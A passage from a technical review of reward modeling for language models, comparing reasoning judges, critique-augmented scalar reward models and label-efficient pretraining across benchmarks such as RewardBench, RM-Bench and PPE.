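| UltraInteract | RewardBench, Reasoning | below 50 | 70.8 | 87.2 | 76.6 |
| UltraInteract | RewardBench, other categories | – | – | 75.0 | 78.0 |

After training on UltraFeedback, STaR-DPO leads the verdict-token model by three points on RewardBench. Most of this lead comes from the Safety category, where STaR-DPO scores 91.0% and the best model without written reasoning scores 81.8%. The two models do about equally well in the other three categories. Mahan and colleagues give a second RewardBench score for the untrained judge, 75.2%. Measured from that score, the gain from training would be almost seven points instead of four.

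The best evidence for written reasoning comes from training on UltraInteract's math, code and logic problems. The Bradley-Terry model and the verdict-token model score about four points higher than STaR-DPO in-distribution, but both do worse than the untrained judge on RewardBench's reasoning problems. The Bradley-Terry model scores below 50% there, which suggests that it learned a cue that goes with good solutions in UltraInteract and bad ones in RewardBench. STaR-DPO scores more than ten points higher than the untrained judge on the same problems, but three points lower on the other categories, which cover ordinary conversation and safety.

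### What 32 votes add

The STaR-DPO figures come from a majority vote over 32 sampled analyses. Mahan and colleagues report that voting adds 1.6 points on UltraFeedback and 3.8 on RewardBench for the judge trained on UltraFeedback. For the judge trained on UltraInteract, it adds 4.6 points in-distribution and 4.9 on RewardBench. Voting makes the final verdict more likely to be the one the judge reaches most often, whether or not that verdict is right. If 60% of the judge's analyses of a pair reach the correct verdict, a vote over 32 is correct about 87% of the time, counting ties as half, but if only 40% do, the vote is correct about 13% of the time.

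On RewardBench, these gains are as large as STaR-DPO's whole lead over the verdict-token model. In the second training round, STaR-DPO scores 81.9% with 32 votes but 78.5% with a single analysis, slightly below the verdict-token model's 78.9%. After training on general preferences, one written analysis brought no measurable benefit over a verdict token.

That comparison may slightly understate how well a single analysis performs, because the analysis was sampled at random. A judge can instead use greedy decoding, which picks the most probable token at each step. *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested both options with DeepSeek-GRM, a reasoning judge with 27 billion parameters. Averaged over several benchmarks, the judge scored 67.9% with one random analysis, 69.9% with greedy decoding and 71.0% with voting over 32 analyses. A single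 greedy analysis therefore achieved about two thirds of the improvement from voting. The score rose to 72.8% when a scalar model rated the 32 analyses and only the 16 it rated highest were counted in the vote.

Voting takes a lot of computation when a judge ranks many answers. A pairwise judge has to write 480 analyses to compare 15 answers with a sixteenth using 32 votes per comparison, while a scalar model needs only 16 passes.

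### Analyses by other authors

An 8-billion-parameter judge could presumably learn more from analyses better than its own. A stronger model could write them, or a model could write them after seeing the label, so that they never support the wrong answer. Mahan and colleagues tried both on UltraFeedback. In the rows for Llama 70B and GPT-4, these models wrote only the first round of analyses, and the judge then learned from its own. All judges in this table learned by imitation, as in STaR-SFT, and all scores use 32 votes.

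| Author of the analyses | UltraFeedback after rounds 1, 2, 3 | RewardBench after rounds 1, 2, 3 |
|---|---|---|
| The judge itself | 68.6, 67.7, 67.4 | 77.3, 77.6, 77.1 |
| Llama 70B, then the judge | 70.5, 70.1, 69.6 | 77.1, 68.8, 63.4 |
| GPT-4, then the judge | 62.9, 68.6, 71.7 | 69.6, 75.6, 78.3 |
| A model that saw the label, every round | 73.1, 73.6, 73.2 | 75.8, 71.9, 69.5 |

Training on analyses written with the label visible brought the judge up to STaR-DPO's level in-distribution, but its RewardBench accuracy fell with every round. The same recipe had a more extreme result on UltraInteract, where in-distribution accuracy rose from 85.1 to 90.8% over the three rounds while RewardBench accuracy fell from 68.6 to 58.2%. Writing an analysis before the verdict therefore does not guarantee good transfer. A judge trained entirely on GPT-4's analyses scored 62.6% in-distribution, five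 points below the untrained judge.

Mahan and colleagues suspect a mismatch between the training text and the judge's own way of writing. The judge can imitate another author's analyses on familiar prompts, but on new prompts it writes analyses unlike any it saw in training and then has to base its verdict on them. The recovery in the GPT-4 row fits this explanation, since accuracy rises once the judge goes back to its own analyses. The Llama 70B row does not fit, because RewardBench accuracy was normal after the round with borrowed analyses and dropped by 14 points during the two rounds with the judge's own.

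Analyses written with the label in view can argue for one side from the first sentence, because their prompt asks why the labeled answer is better. A judge trained to write such analyses may therefore choose a side before comparing the answers, and then only elaborate on that choice. If so, repeated samples should nearly always agree, and voting should help little. This fits the results on UltraInteract, where 32 votes added only 0.4 points for this judge in the final round, compared with 4.6 for STaR-DPO. On UltraFeedback, 32 votes added 2.0 points, so the choice of side is not always fixed at the start.

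The learning rate is another possible cause. The judge trained on label-informed analyses used 2 × 10⁻⁵, twenty times the rate for STaR-SFT and STaR-DPO. Larger updates alone could have erased abilities the judge needed on RewardBench.

### Reinforcement learning on the verdict

Several reasoning judges from 2025 replace the three rounds with continuous reinforcement learning. They include DeepSeek-GRM, RM-R1, J1 and the Reward Reasoning Model (RRM). The judge writes several analyses of the same pair, and each earns a reward if its verdict matches the label. A common algorithm, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), then converts each reward R into an advantage:

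advantage = (R − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group.

Training makes analyses with a positive advantage more probable and those with a negative advantage less probable. If six of eight analyses reach the correct verdict, each of the six has an advantage of 0.58 and each of the other two has an advantage of −1.73. If all eight reach the same verdict, every advantage is zero and the judge learns nothing from the pair. The judge always trains on text it has just written, so this method avoids the style mismatch that comes from training on another author's text.

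It is harder to say whether these judges beat scalar models, because few papers train both on the same data. Liu and colleagues come close by training a Bradley-Terry model from Gemma-2-27B, the same starting model they used for DeepSeek-GRM, with all the training data that a scalar model can use. DeepSeek-GRM writes its own principles for judging a prompt, then critiques the answers and scores each from 1 to 10. The test sets include RMB, a general benchmark, and the two parts of PPE, which cover human preferences and tasks with checkable answers.

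| Model | RewardBench | PPE Preference | PPE Correctness | RMB | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry | 81.7 | 68.3 | 66.7 | 57.9 | 68.6 |
| DeepSeek-GRM, greedy | 86.0 | 64.7 | 59.8 | 69.0 | 69.9 |
| DeepSeek-GRM, 32 votes | 88.5 | 65.3 | 60.4 | 69.0 | 71.0 |

With greedy decoding, the reasoning judge leads by 1.3 points on average, but without RMB the scalar model would lead by about two points. The scalar model is better on both parts of PPE, and its seven-point lead on checkable tasks is surprising because reasoning in writing should help most on these tasks. The training data also differ somewhat, since DeepSeek-GRM learned from general instruction data that a scalar model can't use. An earlier stage of the judge scored 68.8% with the general instruction data and 63.3% without them.

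*RM-R1* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) compares its reasoning judges with published scalar models, which differ from them in both training data and starting model. The best RM-R1 judge averages 81.5% over three benchmarks, and the best scalar model averages 78.8%. On RewardBench alone, that scalar model scores 95.1%, while the highest score for an RM-R1 judge is 91.4%. The reasoning judges score much higher on RM-Bench, which tests whether a reward model can recognize small differences in content despite distracting differences in style.

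*RM-R1* isolates the effect of written reasoning in a better-controlled comparison. It trains two judges from the same 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on the same preference data, one to reason before its verdict and the other to give only the verdict. The reasoning judge scored 0.5 points higher on RewardBench (91.4% vs. 90.9%), 3.7 points higher on RM-Bench and 7.1 points higher on RMB. The small gain on RewardBench is consistent with the single-analysis result for STaR-DPO, but the larger gains on the other two benchmarks suggest that RewardBench understates how much reasoning can help.

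Although the labels were equal in that comparison, the reasoning judge had also been trained, before reinforcement learning, on about 8,700 analyses in which stronger models such as o3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet justified the labeled choice. After this stage alone, it scored 89.0% on RewardBench, compared with 85.8% for the untrained model, even though Mahan and colleagues' account implies that such training should damage transfer. The larger starting model may explain why transfer did not suffer, as may the form of the analyses, which delays the choice between answers. RM-R1 solves a math or code problem itself before it looks for errors in the answers, and writes a list of weighted criteria before it compares conversational ones.

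### A Bradley-Terry loss for written reasoning

Feng, He and colleagues (2026), in *Bradley-Terry Policy Optimization for Generative Preference Modeling*, argue that the usual reward for a correct verdict discards useful structure in preference data. Their pointwise judge writes an analysis and then gives a probability of "Yes" to a question such as whether the answer is good. That probability depends on which analysis the judge happened to write, so they define the answer's score as the average over all the analyses it could write. Let p⁺ be this average for the chosen answer and p⁻ for the rejected one. The loss is

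−ln [p⁺ / (p⁺ + p⁻)],

which is the Bradley-Terry loss with ln p as the score. A program can't list every possible analysis, so training estimates each average from four samples. The direction of the training step is

[p⁻ / (p⁺ + p⁻)] × (∇ ln p⁺ − ∇ ln p⁻),

where ∇ ln p is the change in the parameters that raises ln p fastest. Suppose the four analyses of the chosen answer give "Yes" probabilities of 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.4, and those of the rejected answer average 0.3. Then p⁺ is 0.7 and the weight in front is 0.3. If the averages were 0.95 and 0.05, the weight would be only 0.05. The weight is the probability that the judge currently gives to the wrong ranking, just as in the training step of a scalar model, so training concentrates on pairs that the judge has not yet learned. When Feng and colleagues removed it for one starting model, accuracy on math fell from 81.6 to 62.1%.

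They also trained a scalar model, a pairwise verdict-token model and two GRPO judges on the same pairs. The pairwise GRPO judge stands in for RM-R1, RRM and one version of J1. The pointwise GRPO judge stands in for J1's other version, which scores each answer separately and earns a reward if the chosen answer gets the higher score. The table shows percent accuracy averaged over four starting models with 3 to 8 billion parameters.

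| Reward model | Helpful and harmless | Instruction following | Math |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scalar | 67.9 | 59.5 | 79.6 |
| Verdict token, pairwise | 68.0 | 51.0 | 75.2 |
| Reasoning, GRPO, pairwise | 63.6 | 51.7 | 51.0 |
| Reasoning, GRPO, pointwise | 57.2 | 50.0 | 52.7 |
| Reasoning, Bradley-Terry loss | 70.4 | 61.4 | 84.7 |

The reasoning judge trained with the Bradley-Terry loss beats the scalar model on every task with every starting model, using one greedy analysis per answer without voting. This is better evidence that reasoning helps than a comparison between published models, because both models here use the same labels and starting models. But it provides little evidence about transfer, because each judge is tested on the kind of task it was trained on.

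The GRPO results are so low that they may partly reflect the setup. Feng and colleagues test each pair in both orders and count any accuracy below 50% as 50%. A judge that always picks the first answer, or often fails to give its verdict in the required format, would therefore score close to 50% even if it could tell good solutions from bad. To check whether lack of practice with the format explained the low scores, they tested the published 7-billion-parameter RM-R1 judge, which had both fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. It scored 55.0% on their math pairs, and 55.9% after further training on them. It gets 85.2% on RewardBench, so its low scores on the math pairs are hard to attribute to the training objective alone.

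### How much the judge could already do

Unlike a scalar model, a reasoning judge can already tell good answers from bad ones to some degree before training. Its accuracy on unfamiliar prompts therefore reflects both this ability and what it learned from the labels. Testing the judge on those prompts before training shows how much of its accuracy was already there.

*R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) trained Qwen3 models with 8 and 14 billion parameters by reinforcement learning on verdicts alone and tested them before and after. The last column of the table shows how much of the trained judge's accuracy above 50% was present before training.

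| Judge | Test set | Untrained | Trained | Present before training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| STaR-DPO, UltraFeedback | RewardBench | 77.8 | 81.9 | 87% |
| STaR-DPO, UltraInteract | RewardBench, Reasoning | 76.6 | 87.2 | 72% |
| STaR-DPO, UltraInteract | RewardBench, other categories | 78.0 | 75.0 | 112% |
| RM-R1, 32B | RewardBench | 85.8 | 91.4 | 86% |
| Qwen3 8B | RewardBench 2 | 82.7 | 89.2 | 83% |
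| Qwen3 8B | PPE Preference | 62.2 | 63.7 | 89% |
| Qwen3 14B | RewardBench 2 | 87.9 | 88.1 | 99% |
| Qwen3 14B | PPE Preference | 65.2 | 65.7 | 97% |

These judges had most of their ability on unfamiliar prompts before they were trained on any of the preference labels. Where a reasoning judge beats a scalar model, much of its lead may therefore come from training that preserved this ability. The clearest example is STaR-DPO trained on UltraInteract. Outside the reasoning category, the labels gave it no net improvement, yet it still scored 75%. The judge trained on label-informed analyses started with the same ability, used the same labels and also wrote an analysis before its verdict, but it lost most of its advantage over guessing.

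Training may mainly have taught the verdict-token model to express in one token a judgment it could already reach by writing an analysis. The untrained judge scores 60.6% on RewardBench when it gives only a verdict and 77.8% when it writes an analysis first. Training on UltraFeedback raised the verdict-token model's accuracy to 78.9%. It looks like an exception in the table because only 37% of its above-chance accuracy was present before training, but that measure doesn't count what the untrained judge could do with a written analysis.

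The judges' ability before training can't explain all of these results. STaR-DPO gained more than ten points on RewardBench's reasoning problems after training on other reasoning problems, and *RM-R1* reports gains of about nine points on both Chat Hard and Reasoning. Even a judge whose overall accuracy stayed the same could have changed, if it got some pairs right that it used to get wrong and lost as many others. None of these papers reports how many individual verdicts changed.

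The choice of starting model can matter as much as specialized training. In tests by Lai and colleagues, RRM-32B, which was built as a reward model, and Qwen3 14B, which had no specialized training, scored within a point of each other on three benchmarks. A comparison between a new reasoning judge and an older scalar model can therefore reflect progress in language models more than any advantage of reasoning.

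### Correct verdicts for the wrong reasons

A reward for correct verdicts does not depend on whether the judge's analysis is sound. In one example, a user is upset about a failed presentation, and a judge correctly picks a kind answer over a clinical one, but does so because the kind answer uses a bulleted list. The same reasoning would favor a clinical answer with bullets. Lai and colleagues, who give this example, measure how often judges reach correct verdicts for the wrong reasons by having Gemini 3 Pro check whether a judge's analysis contains the decisive point in a reference explanation. On HelpSteer3, a set of human preferences with written reasons, verdict-only training raised the 14B judge's accuracy from 74.1% to 75.5%, but it also raised the share of its correct verdicts with the wrong reasons from 40.0% to 46.9%.

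The 8B judge showed little change, and the measure partly rewards agreement with Gemini, which also wrote the reference explanations. In *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) avoid rewarding agreement with Gemini by comparing the judge's reasons with human ones. They split the HelpSteer3 annotators' comments into separate points and measure the share that a judge mentions. Verdict-only training lowered this share from 25.1% to 21.1% on HelpSteer3 and from 23.9% to 16.8% on creative writing, which was not in the training data. It also raised the share of the judge's reasons that praised one answer without mentioning the other from 18% to 62%.

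Such shortcuts could hurt transfer, because a cue that predicts the label in one dataset may not in another. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *RIGHTDIFF*, found this pattern in an 8B judge first trained on analyses by a stronger model. Verdict-only reinforcement learning then raised its RewardBench accuracy from 84.2 to 85.4% but lowered its RM-Bench accuracy from 73.5 to 71.8%. The share of correct verdicts with the wrong reasons almost doubled, from 11.5 to 21.6%. Both accuracy changes are small, but they are consistent with reliance on shortcuts, since RM-Bench is designed to detect judges that rely on style.

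All three groups respond by rewarding an analysis only if the verdict is correct and the reasons match a reference. With this reward, the *RIGHTDIFF* judge reached 86.1% on RewardBench and 76.1% on RM-Bench, and its share of wrong reasons fell to 5.1%. In *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, the change raised accuracy over verdict-only training by two to three points on RM-Bench and by six to nine on JudgeBench, a set of difficult knowledge and reasoning problems. But reference reasons contain much more information than a preference label, and they come from human annotators or a stronger model. None of the three papers trains a scalar model with access to the same reasons, so their results don't show whether a judge has to write its own analysis to benefit from the reasons.

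## Feeding written critiques to a scalar reward model

Adding written critiques to a scalar reward model's input changes only the text that the score head reads, so it tests the value of written analysis without a verdict token. Three papers from 2024 reported large benefits, including gains of about five to six points on RewardBench and a claim that one pair with critiques is as useful as 40 ordinary pairs. When other groups used the same methods to train models on their own data, the gain was about one point or less.

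### From critique to score

If c is a critique of answer y to prompt x, the score becomes ⟨u, h(x, y, c)⟩, and the loss for a preference pair is

−ln σ(r(x, y⁺, c⁺) − r(x, y⁻, c⁻)).

Each answer has its own critique, written without sight of the other answer, so the model remains pointwise.

*Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) gives the usual argument for why critiques should help. A preference label doesn't show which qualities of the answers decided it, so a scalar model has to infer them from patterns across many pairs and may learn superficial ones. A critique supplies possible reasons for the preference. If a stronger model writes the critique, it also adds that model's knowledge, while a critique the reward model writes itself adds only computation.

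Ankner and colleagues train their model in three steps:

1. The model learns to reproduce critiques by a much larger one, Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct.
2. It writes its own critiques of all the training answers, and these replace the larger model's.
3. It gains a score head and trains on the Bradley-Terry loss plus λ times the ordinary next-token loss on its own critiques, which preserves its ability to write them.

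The training prompts come from UltraFeedback and UltraInteract in equal numbers. Llama-3-8B-Instruct wrote two answers to each prompt. The 405B teacher model labeled the better answer and also wrote the first critiques.

### A five-point gain and later reruns

On RewardBench, the critique models beat plain scalar models by 4.65 points when both started from Llama 3 8B and by 5.84 when both started from Llama 3 70B. They also selected better answers in best-of-16 sampling on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult prompts, but the win rate rose by only 1.84 points for the 8B model and 0.89 for the 70B. The 405B labeler judged those wins, so they measure agreement with it on new prompts.

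Poor tuning of the baseline is unlikely to explain the critique model's advantage. For the 8B models, Ankner and colleagues tried three learning rates and one to three epochs, and the baseline did best with the middle learning rate and two epochs. The critique model did best at the lowest learning rate and the highest λ they tried, so a wider search might have helped it more than the baseline.

A bigger concern is that the two models had different starting points. The critique model had been fine-tuned on the 405B model's writing before it received a score head, while the plain model started from a Llama 3 base model with no instruction tuning. Some of the gain could come from this extra training rather than from reading critiques. Training the fine-tuned model with a score head but no critiques in its input would have measured how much.

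Three later papers compare plain and critique-augmented scalar models from the same starting model. The table gives the gain from critiques in percentage points.

| Comparison by | Critique method | Starting model | Test | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ankner and colleagues | Their own | Llama 3 8B | RewardBench | 4.7 |
| Ankner and colleagues | Their own | Llama 3 70B | RewardBench | 5.8 |
| Yu and colleagues | Ankner's | Llama 3.1 70B Instruct | RewardBench | 1.2 |
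| Yu and colleagues | Ye's | Llama 3.1 70B Instruct | RewardBench | 0.9 |
| Liu and colleagues | Ankner's | Gemma 2 27B | Average of four benchmarks | 0.1 |
| Feng and colleagues | Critiques by the untrained starting model | Llama 3.2 3B Instruct | Helpful and harmless | −0.1 |
| Feng and colleagues | Critiques by the untrained starting model | Llama 3.2 3B Instruct | Instruction following | 0.9 |
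| Feng and colleagues | Critiques by the untrained starting model | Llama 3.2 3B Instruct | Math | 0.9 |

Model size does not explain the drop, because Ankner's method gained 5.8 points with one 70B model and 1.2 with another. The second model had already been trained to follow instructions, and its scalar version without critiques scored 86.4%, compared with about 77% for the equivalent 70B model in the original paper. The training data also differed, so instruction tuning may not fully explain the drop.

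The average effect in Liu and colleagues' comparison combines large gains and losses. Critiques raised accuracy by 5.5 points on RMB but lowered it by 4.3 on PPE's checkable tasks, where written analysis ought to be most useful. Their version uses one Gemma model to write critiques and another to score them, so it does not exactly replicate the original.

Feng and colleagues tested the simplest version, in which a small model wrote critiques without any training for the task and a scalar model learned to read them. The gains of up to 0.9 points are well within chance for test sets of 784 to 1,000 pairs. With the same starting model, their reasoning judge trained with the Bradley-Terry loss beat the plain scalar model by 1.3 to 4.4 points, which suggests that an analysis helps more if the model learns to write it for scoring. But that judge also uses the probability of "Yes" as its score instead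 of a score head, so the training of the analysis is not the only difference between the two setups.

### Good critiques and poor ones

Ye and colleagues varied the critique writer and the starting model. They trained on 5,000 human-labeled conversations, and each writer supplied critiques for both training and testing. The table shows RewardBench accuracy in percent, averaged over the four categories. Command R is a version of the Command 35B base model that had already been trained on a large amount of preference data.

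| Writer of the critiques | Llama 2 7B base | Command 35B base | Command R 35B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49.7 | 56.5 | 69.5 |
| Llama 2 7B Chat | 47.0 | 57.3 | 61.2 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 53.9 | 57.6 | 61.9 |
| Llama 2 70B Chat | 52.9 | 59.2 | 64.8 |
| Command R | 51.6 | 59.2 | 65.8 |
| Command R+ | 54.7 | 61.4 | 61.1 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 58.0 | 68.0 | 70.4 |

GPT-4's critiques raise accuracy by 8 points for the smaller base model and 11 to 12 for the larger one. The paper's text reports gains of 16 and 14 points, but its category accuracies do not support those figures. Critiques can also make a model that already judges well less accurate. For Command R, critiques from five of the six writers lower accuracy by four to eight points, and GPT-4's raise it by only one. On PandaLM, a separate test set of 762 prompts, GPT-4's critiques lower Command R's accuracy from 63.4 to 51.3%.

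Critique quality matters, but it is hard to measure. Ye and colleagues used GPT-4's critiques as a reference and calculated how much of the reference each model's critiques covered and how accurate their points were. Llama 2 7B Chat had a combined score of 0.55, while the other four models scored between 0.62 and 0.64. The measure identifies the weakest model but can't rank the rest. Mixtral scored highest, yet its critiques help the Command base model less than those of three lower-scoring models.

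Even the best of these models is much less accurate than the version of GPT-4 that wrote its critiques. Yu and colleagues list a RewardBench accuracy of 86.0% for that version as an untrained judge. A developer who can afford GPT-4's critiques at test time would rank answers more accurately on this benchmark by using GPT-4 to judge them directly.

Ye and colleagues argue that critiques do more than pass on the judgment of the model that wrote them, because Command R+ did badly when asked to grade answers directly, scoring only 6.7% on Reasoning. But they counted ties between its whole-number grades as wrong, and many of its errors were ties, so the score is weak evidence of whether Command R+ could tell the answers apart.

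A scalar model can also learn to rely too heavily on good critiques. Ankner and colleagues trained a version that skips the second step, so its score head was trained on the 405B model's critiques but was given the reward model's own critiques at test time. RewardBench accuracy fell by 5.60 points for the 8B model and 3.03 for the 70B model, which left the 8B model about one point below the plain scalar model. The 405B model had also chosen the labels, so its critiques probably revealed which answer it had chosen, and the score head could learn to score answers by that choice instead of by their quality.

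After training on its own critiques, the model can rank answers correctly even when a critique is wrong. One RewardBench problem is to find the smallest number that is one less than twice its reciprocal. The answer is −2, but the rejected solution gives −1. The 8B model's critique of that solution wrongly gives −1 as the only valid answer. The model still scored the correct solution higher, at 0.0027 against −0.0149, although this gap implies only a 50.4% probability that the correct solution is better.

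Liu and colleagues found that the reward model's score barely varies between sampled critiques, even when the critiques differ a lot. This protects the model from a single bad critique but leaves little to gain from averaging several. Averaging over eight critiques added 0.3 points in their tests. Ankner and colleagues found that averaging helped only on reasoning problems, by at most 0.7 points, and mainly when solutions were one or two sentences long. With more than eight critiques, accuracy on longer solutions fell.

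Yu and colleagues try to remove poor critiques before training. Their starting model, Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, writes ten critiques of each answer, each with a grade from 1 to 10. They discard a pair if the chosen answer's average grade is not higher than the rejected one's. The same model then either rates the remaining critiques and keeps the best two for each answer, or summarizes them into new ones. Without the filter, accuracy fell, especially on Chat Hard. The filter also removes pairs with doubtful labels, which could help a plain scalar model too, and the paper does not separate this effect from that of better critiques.

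Training averages their loss over sets of critiques, so one misleading critique can account for most of it. Suppose a pair has two equally likely sets of critiques, and the model gives the correct ranking a probability of 0.9 with one and 0.3 with the other. The two losses are 0.11 and 1.20, which average to 0.65. The average probability is 0.6, which would give a loss of only 0.51. The average loss is never lower than the loss of the average probability.

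A model's critique writing improves with repeated passes over varied critiques, but a score head tends to overfit after one pass, so Yu and colleagues train only on critiques in the first epoch. In the second epoch, the weight on the critique loss falls steadily from 1 to 0.1 while the weight on the Bradley-Terry loss rises from 0 to 0.9. Constant weights and the reverse order both lowered accuracy.

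Human critiques are an alternative to filtering, but short ones may not help. *MM-RLHF* (2025), which applies the hybrid to models that also process images, reports no significant improvement from training on annotators' brief notes and uses expanded versions instead. In an early trial by Ye and colleagues, however, a small set of human critiques did slightly better than GPT-4's. To reduce the number of human critiques needed, *EnGRICH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses 12,000 pairs with critiques to train a model that checks the reasoning on 48,000 pairs with only labels, though for a reasoning judge rather than a scalar model.

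### How many labels a critique is worth

The claim that one pair with a critique matches 40 pairs without comes from Ye and colleagues' learning curve for plain scalar models. They trained these models from the Command 35B base model on 5,000, 50,000, 100,000 and 200,000 pairs, then used the curve to estimate how many pairs a plain model needs to match the accuracy of a model trained on 5,000 pairs with critiques.

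| Writer of the critiques | Accuracy with 5,000 pairs | Plain pairs for the same accuracy | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Command R | 59.2 | about 62,000 | 12 |
| Llama 2 70B Chat | 59.2 | about 62,000 | 12 |
| Command R+ | 61.4 | about 90,000 | 18 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 68.0 | more than 200,000 | more than 40 |

The ratio of 40 is 200,000 labels divided by 5,000, and the experiment stopped at 200,000 before the plain model reached 68.0%. The true ratio is above 40 if the plain model would have reached that accuracy with more labels, and undefined if it would have leveled off below it.

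The ratio of 18 for Command R+ does compare models at equal accuracy, but it is imprecise. The plain model gains 2.2 points between 62,000 and 90,000 labels, or one point per 13,000 labels. A one-point error in the critique model's accuracy, about the standard error on RewardBench, would therefore move the ratio to 15 or 21. The 5,000 pairs also need 10,000 critiques, one per answer. These save 85,000 labels, or 8.5 per critique, not counting the critiques needed at test time.

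A more serious problem is that critiques and extra labels improve different categories. With 5,000 pairs, the plain model gets 24.9% right on Chat, far below chance, but 69.3% on Chat Hard, where the rejected answers are superficially appealing. The model may have learned to mark down answers that look good. With more labels, its Chat accuracy rises to 91% but its Chat Hard accuracy falls. The paper reports the 91% at 10,000 pairs, but that is not one of its four training sizes, so the figure may be a typo for 100,000.

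Even if every pair counts equally, which gives Chat the least weight, the rise in Chat accuracy alone would add 8 points to the overall score. With the same weighting, the plain model gains only 6 points between 5,000 and 90,000 pairs. If its Chat accuracy is near 91% by then, its accuracy in the other categories must have fallen slightly on average. Command R+'s critiques, by contrast, leave Chat at 30.7% and raise Reasoning from 71.8% to 81.4%. The ratio of 18 therefore compares a gain in judging reasoning, from critiques, with the correction of a fault in judging ordinary conversation, from more pairs.

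The fault may also come from the training setup. Ye and colleagues used a fixed learning rate of 8 × 10⁻⁵ for the Command models and do not report tuning it for the plain baseline. That rate is 16 times the best rate for Ankner and colleagues' plain 8B model. A better-tuned baseline might have needed far fewer labels to judge ordinary conversation correctly.

The advantage disappears as labels accumulate. The curves for plain pairs and for pairs with Command R+'s critiques meet at around 200,000 labels. This may help explain why Liu and colleagues found almost no average gain, since their preference data for reinforcement learning contained 237,000 examples.

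Yu and colleagues report that their critique model beats the standard scalar model on RewardBench with only 10% of the labels. But the scalar model scores only 86.4% with all the labels, 2.4 points more than the untrained judge scores with none (84.0%). Much of the critique model's label efficiency may therefore come from what the starting model could already do.

### Familiar and unseen prompts

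None of the three 2024 papers reports accuracy on held-out pairs from its own training data. Feng and colleagues did test in-distribution and found no clear gain from untrained critiques. The best evidence on unseen prompts comes from Yu and colleagues, who tested on CrossEval (1,181 pairs on reasoning, coding, tool use and English), QA Feedback (about 2,000 pairs of answers to open-ended questions) and SHP (3,000 pairs from Reddit). All models in the table start from Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct.

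| Model | RewardBench | CrossEval | QA Feedback | SHP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained judge | 84.0 | 71.8 | 59.2 | 63.3 |
| Plain scalar | 86.4 | 70.1 | 58.3 | 65.1 |
| Ankner's method | 87.6 | 72.0 | 59.2 | 64.8 |
| Yu's method, summarized critiques | 89.6 | 73.0 | 60.4 | 67.9 |
| Yu's method, ranked critiques | 90.5 | 74.7 | 60.2 | 66.2 |

Both versions of Yu's method beat the plain scalar model on all three unseen test sets, by 2.6 points on average (the paper's figure of 4% is a relative improvement). The plain model is less accurate than the untrained judge on CrossEval and QA Feedback, while Yu's models are more accurate than the judge on every test set. Critiques may help a scalar model keep abilities it would otherwise lose in training, as written analysis seems to do for some reasoning judges. The individual leads are small, each accuracy has a standard error of about one point,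 and all the results come from one starting model.

The larger gain on RewardBench is harder to attribute to critiques alone. Most of it comes from Safety, where accuracy rises from 83.8% to more than 94%. Yu and colleagues use different critique instructions for different tasks, and the safety instructions state that the better response should not answer harmful requests or refuse harmless ones, which is almost exactly what the Safety category tests. The plain scalar model receives only the prompt and the answer, so it has to learn this rule from its labels.

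A smaller experiment gives more direct evidence that critiques reduce reliance on surface cues. In RewardBench's math problems, people wrote most of the correct solutions and GPT-4 wrote the incorrect ones, and the final answer is marked differently in the two sets. A scalar model could use this difference to pick the correct solution without checking any math, which may be why Razin and colleagues' math-trained scalar models did so well on these problems. When Yu and colleagues gave the incorrect solutions the same format as the correct ones, the accuracy of their model without critiques fell from 80.3% to 76.9%, while their two critique models lost only 0.7 and 0.4 percentage points.

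## Counting the labels: unlabeled pretraining, small fine-tuning sets and borrowed supervision

Critiques save preference labels by adding written judgments to the training data. Wang and colleagues instead add unlabeled answers. Their full model, GRAM, is a verdict-token model that trains on these answers before it trains on preferences. After fine-tuning on 3,000 labeled pairs of summaries, it picks the better summary 75.6% of the time, compared with 77.8% for a model trained on 92,000 pairs. GRAM had already used 400,000 general preference labels, which the apparent thirtyfold saving leaves out. Papers on reasoning judges also report small label counts, and most of these counts omit other supervision, such as text written by a stronger model or labels used to select the training pairs.

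### Learning to write two answers

GRAM's first stage trains the language model to write two answers, y₁ and y₂, to the same prompt x. The loss is

−ln π(y₁ | x) − ln π(y₂ | x, y₁),

where π is the probability that the model gives to an answer's text. The first term is the usual loss for instruction tuning. The second term is less common, because the model predicts another answer with the first one in view. Wang and colleagues expect this to teach the model how answers to a prompt differ, which should make them easier to compare later. Nothing in the loss depends on which answer is better, so training can also use each pair in reverse order. The second stage is verdict-token training on preference labels, with label smoothing.

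To imitate unlabeled data, they took pairs from Unified-Feedback and ignored the labels. Outside an experiment, a language model could write such pairs cheaply.

In the paper's 3B model, pretraining alone raises RewardBench accuracy from 78.8 to 82.1%. It also raises in-distribution accuracy from 65.3 to 68.4%, which closes the gap to the scalar model (68.3%). Adding the paper's own variant of smoothing brings accuracy to 83.6% on RewardBench and 70.6% in-distribution.

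About half of the first stage's benefit seems to come from ordinary instruction tuning. Skipping that stage lowers GRAM's RewardBench score by 3.9 points, while removing only the second answer's term lowers it by 1.9. Wang and colleagues also report "comparable performance" from a version trained with only the first stage and no preference labels, as long as the prompt ends in a marker that forces a verdict. If that result holds, preference labels account for only a small part of GRAM's accuracy on this benchmark.

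### 3,000 labels against 92,000

Wang and colleagues tested how well GRAM adapts to a new task by fine-tuning it on up to 10,000 labeled pairs from either a summary dataset or a harmlessness dataset. They compared it with models trained on all 92,000 summary pairs or all 42,000 harmlessness pairs.

The thirtyfold ratio for summaries compares models at different accuracies. The model trained on 92,000 pairs is 2.2 points better, and the paper doesn't report how many labels it would need to reach 75.6%. Another of the paper's experiments, in which a model without pretraining scored 56.5% after 5,000 summary labels, allows a rough estimate. If accuracy rose linearly with the logarithm of the label count, from that point to 77.8% at 92,000, it would pass 75.6% at about 68,000 labels. The ratio would then be about 23, or smaller if accuracy rose more slowly toward the end.

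The general labels matter more because they bring GRAM's total to 403,000 labels, and it still reached a lower accuracy than the other model did with 92,000. But a developer can reuse the general labels for other tasks. If each new task takes 3,000 labels instead of 92,000, GRAM needs fewer labels in total from the fifth task on, ignoring the difference in accuracy.

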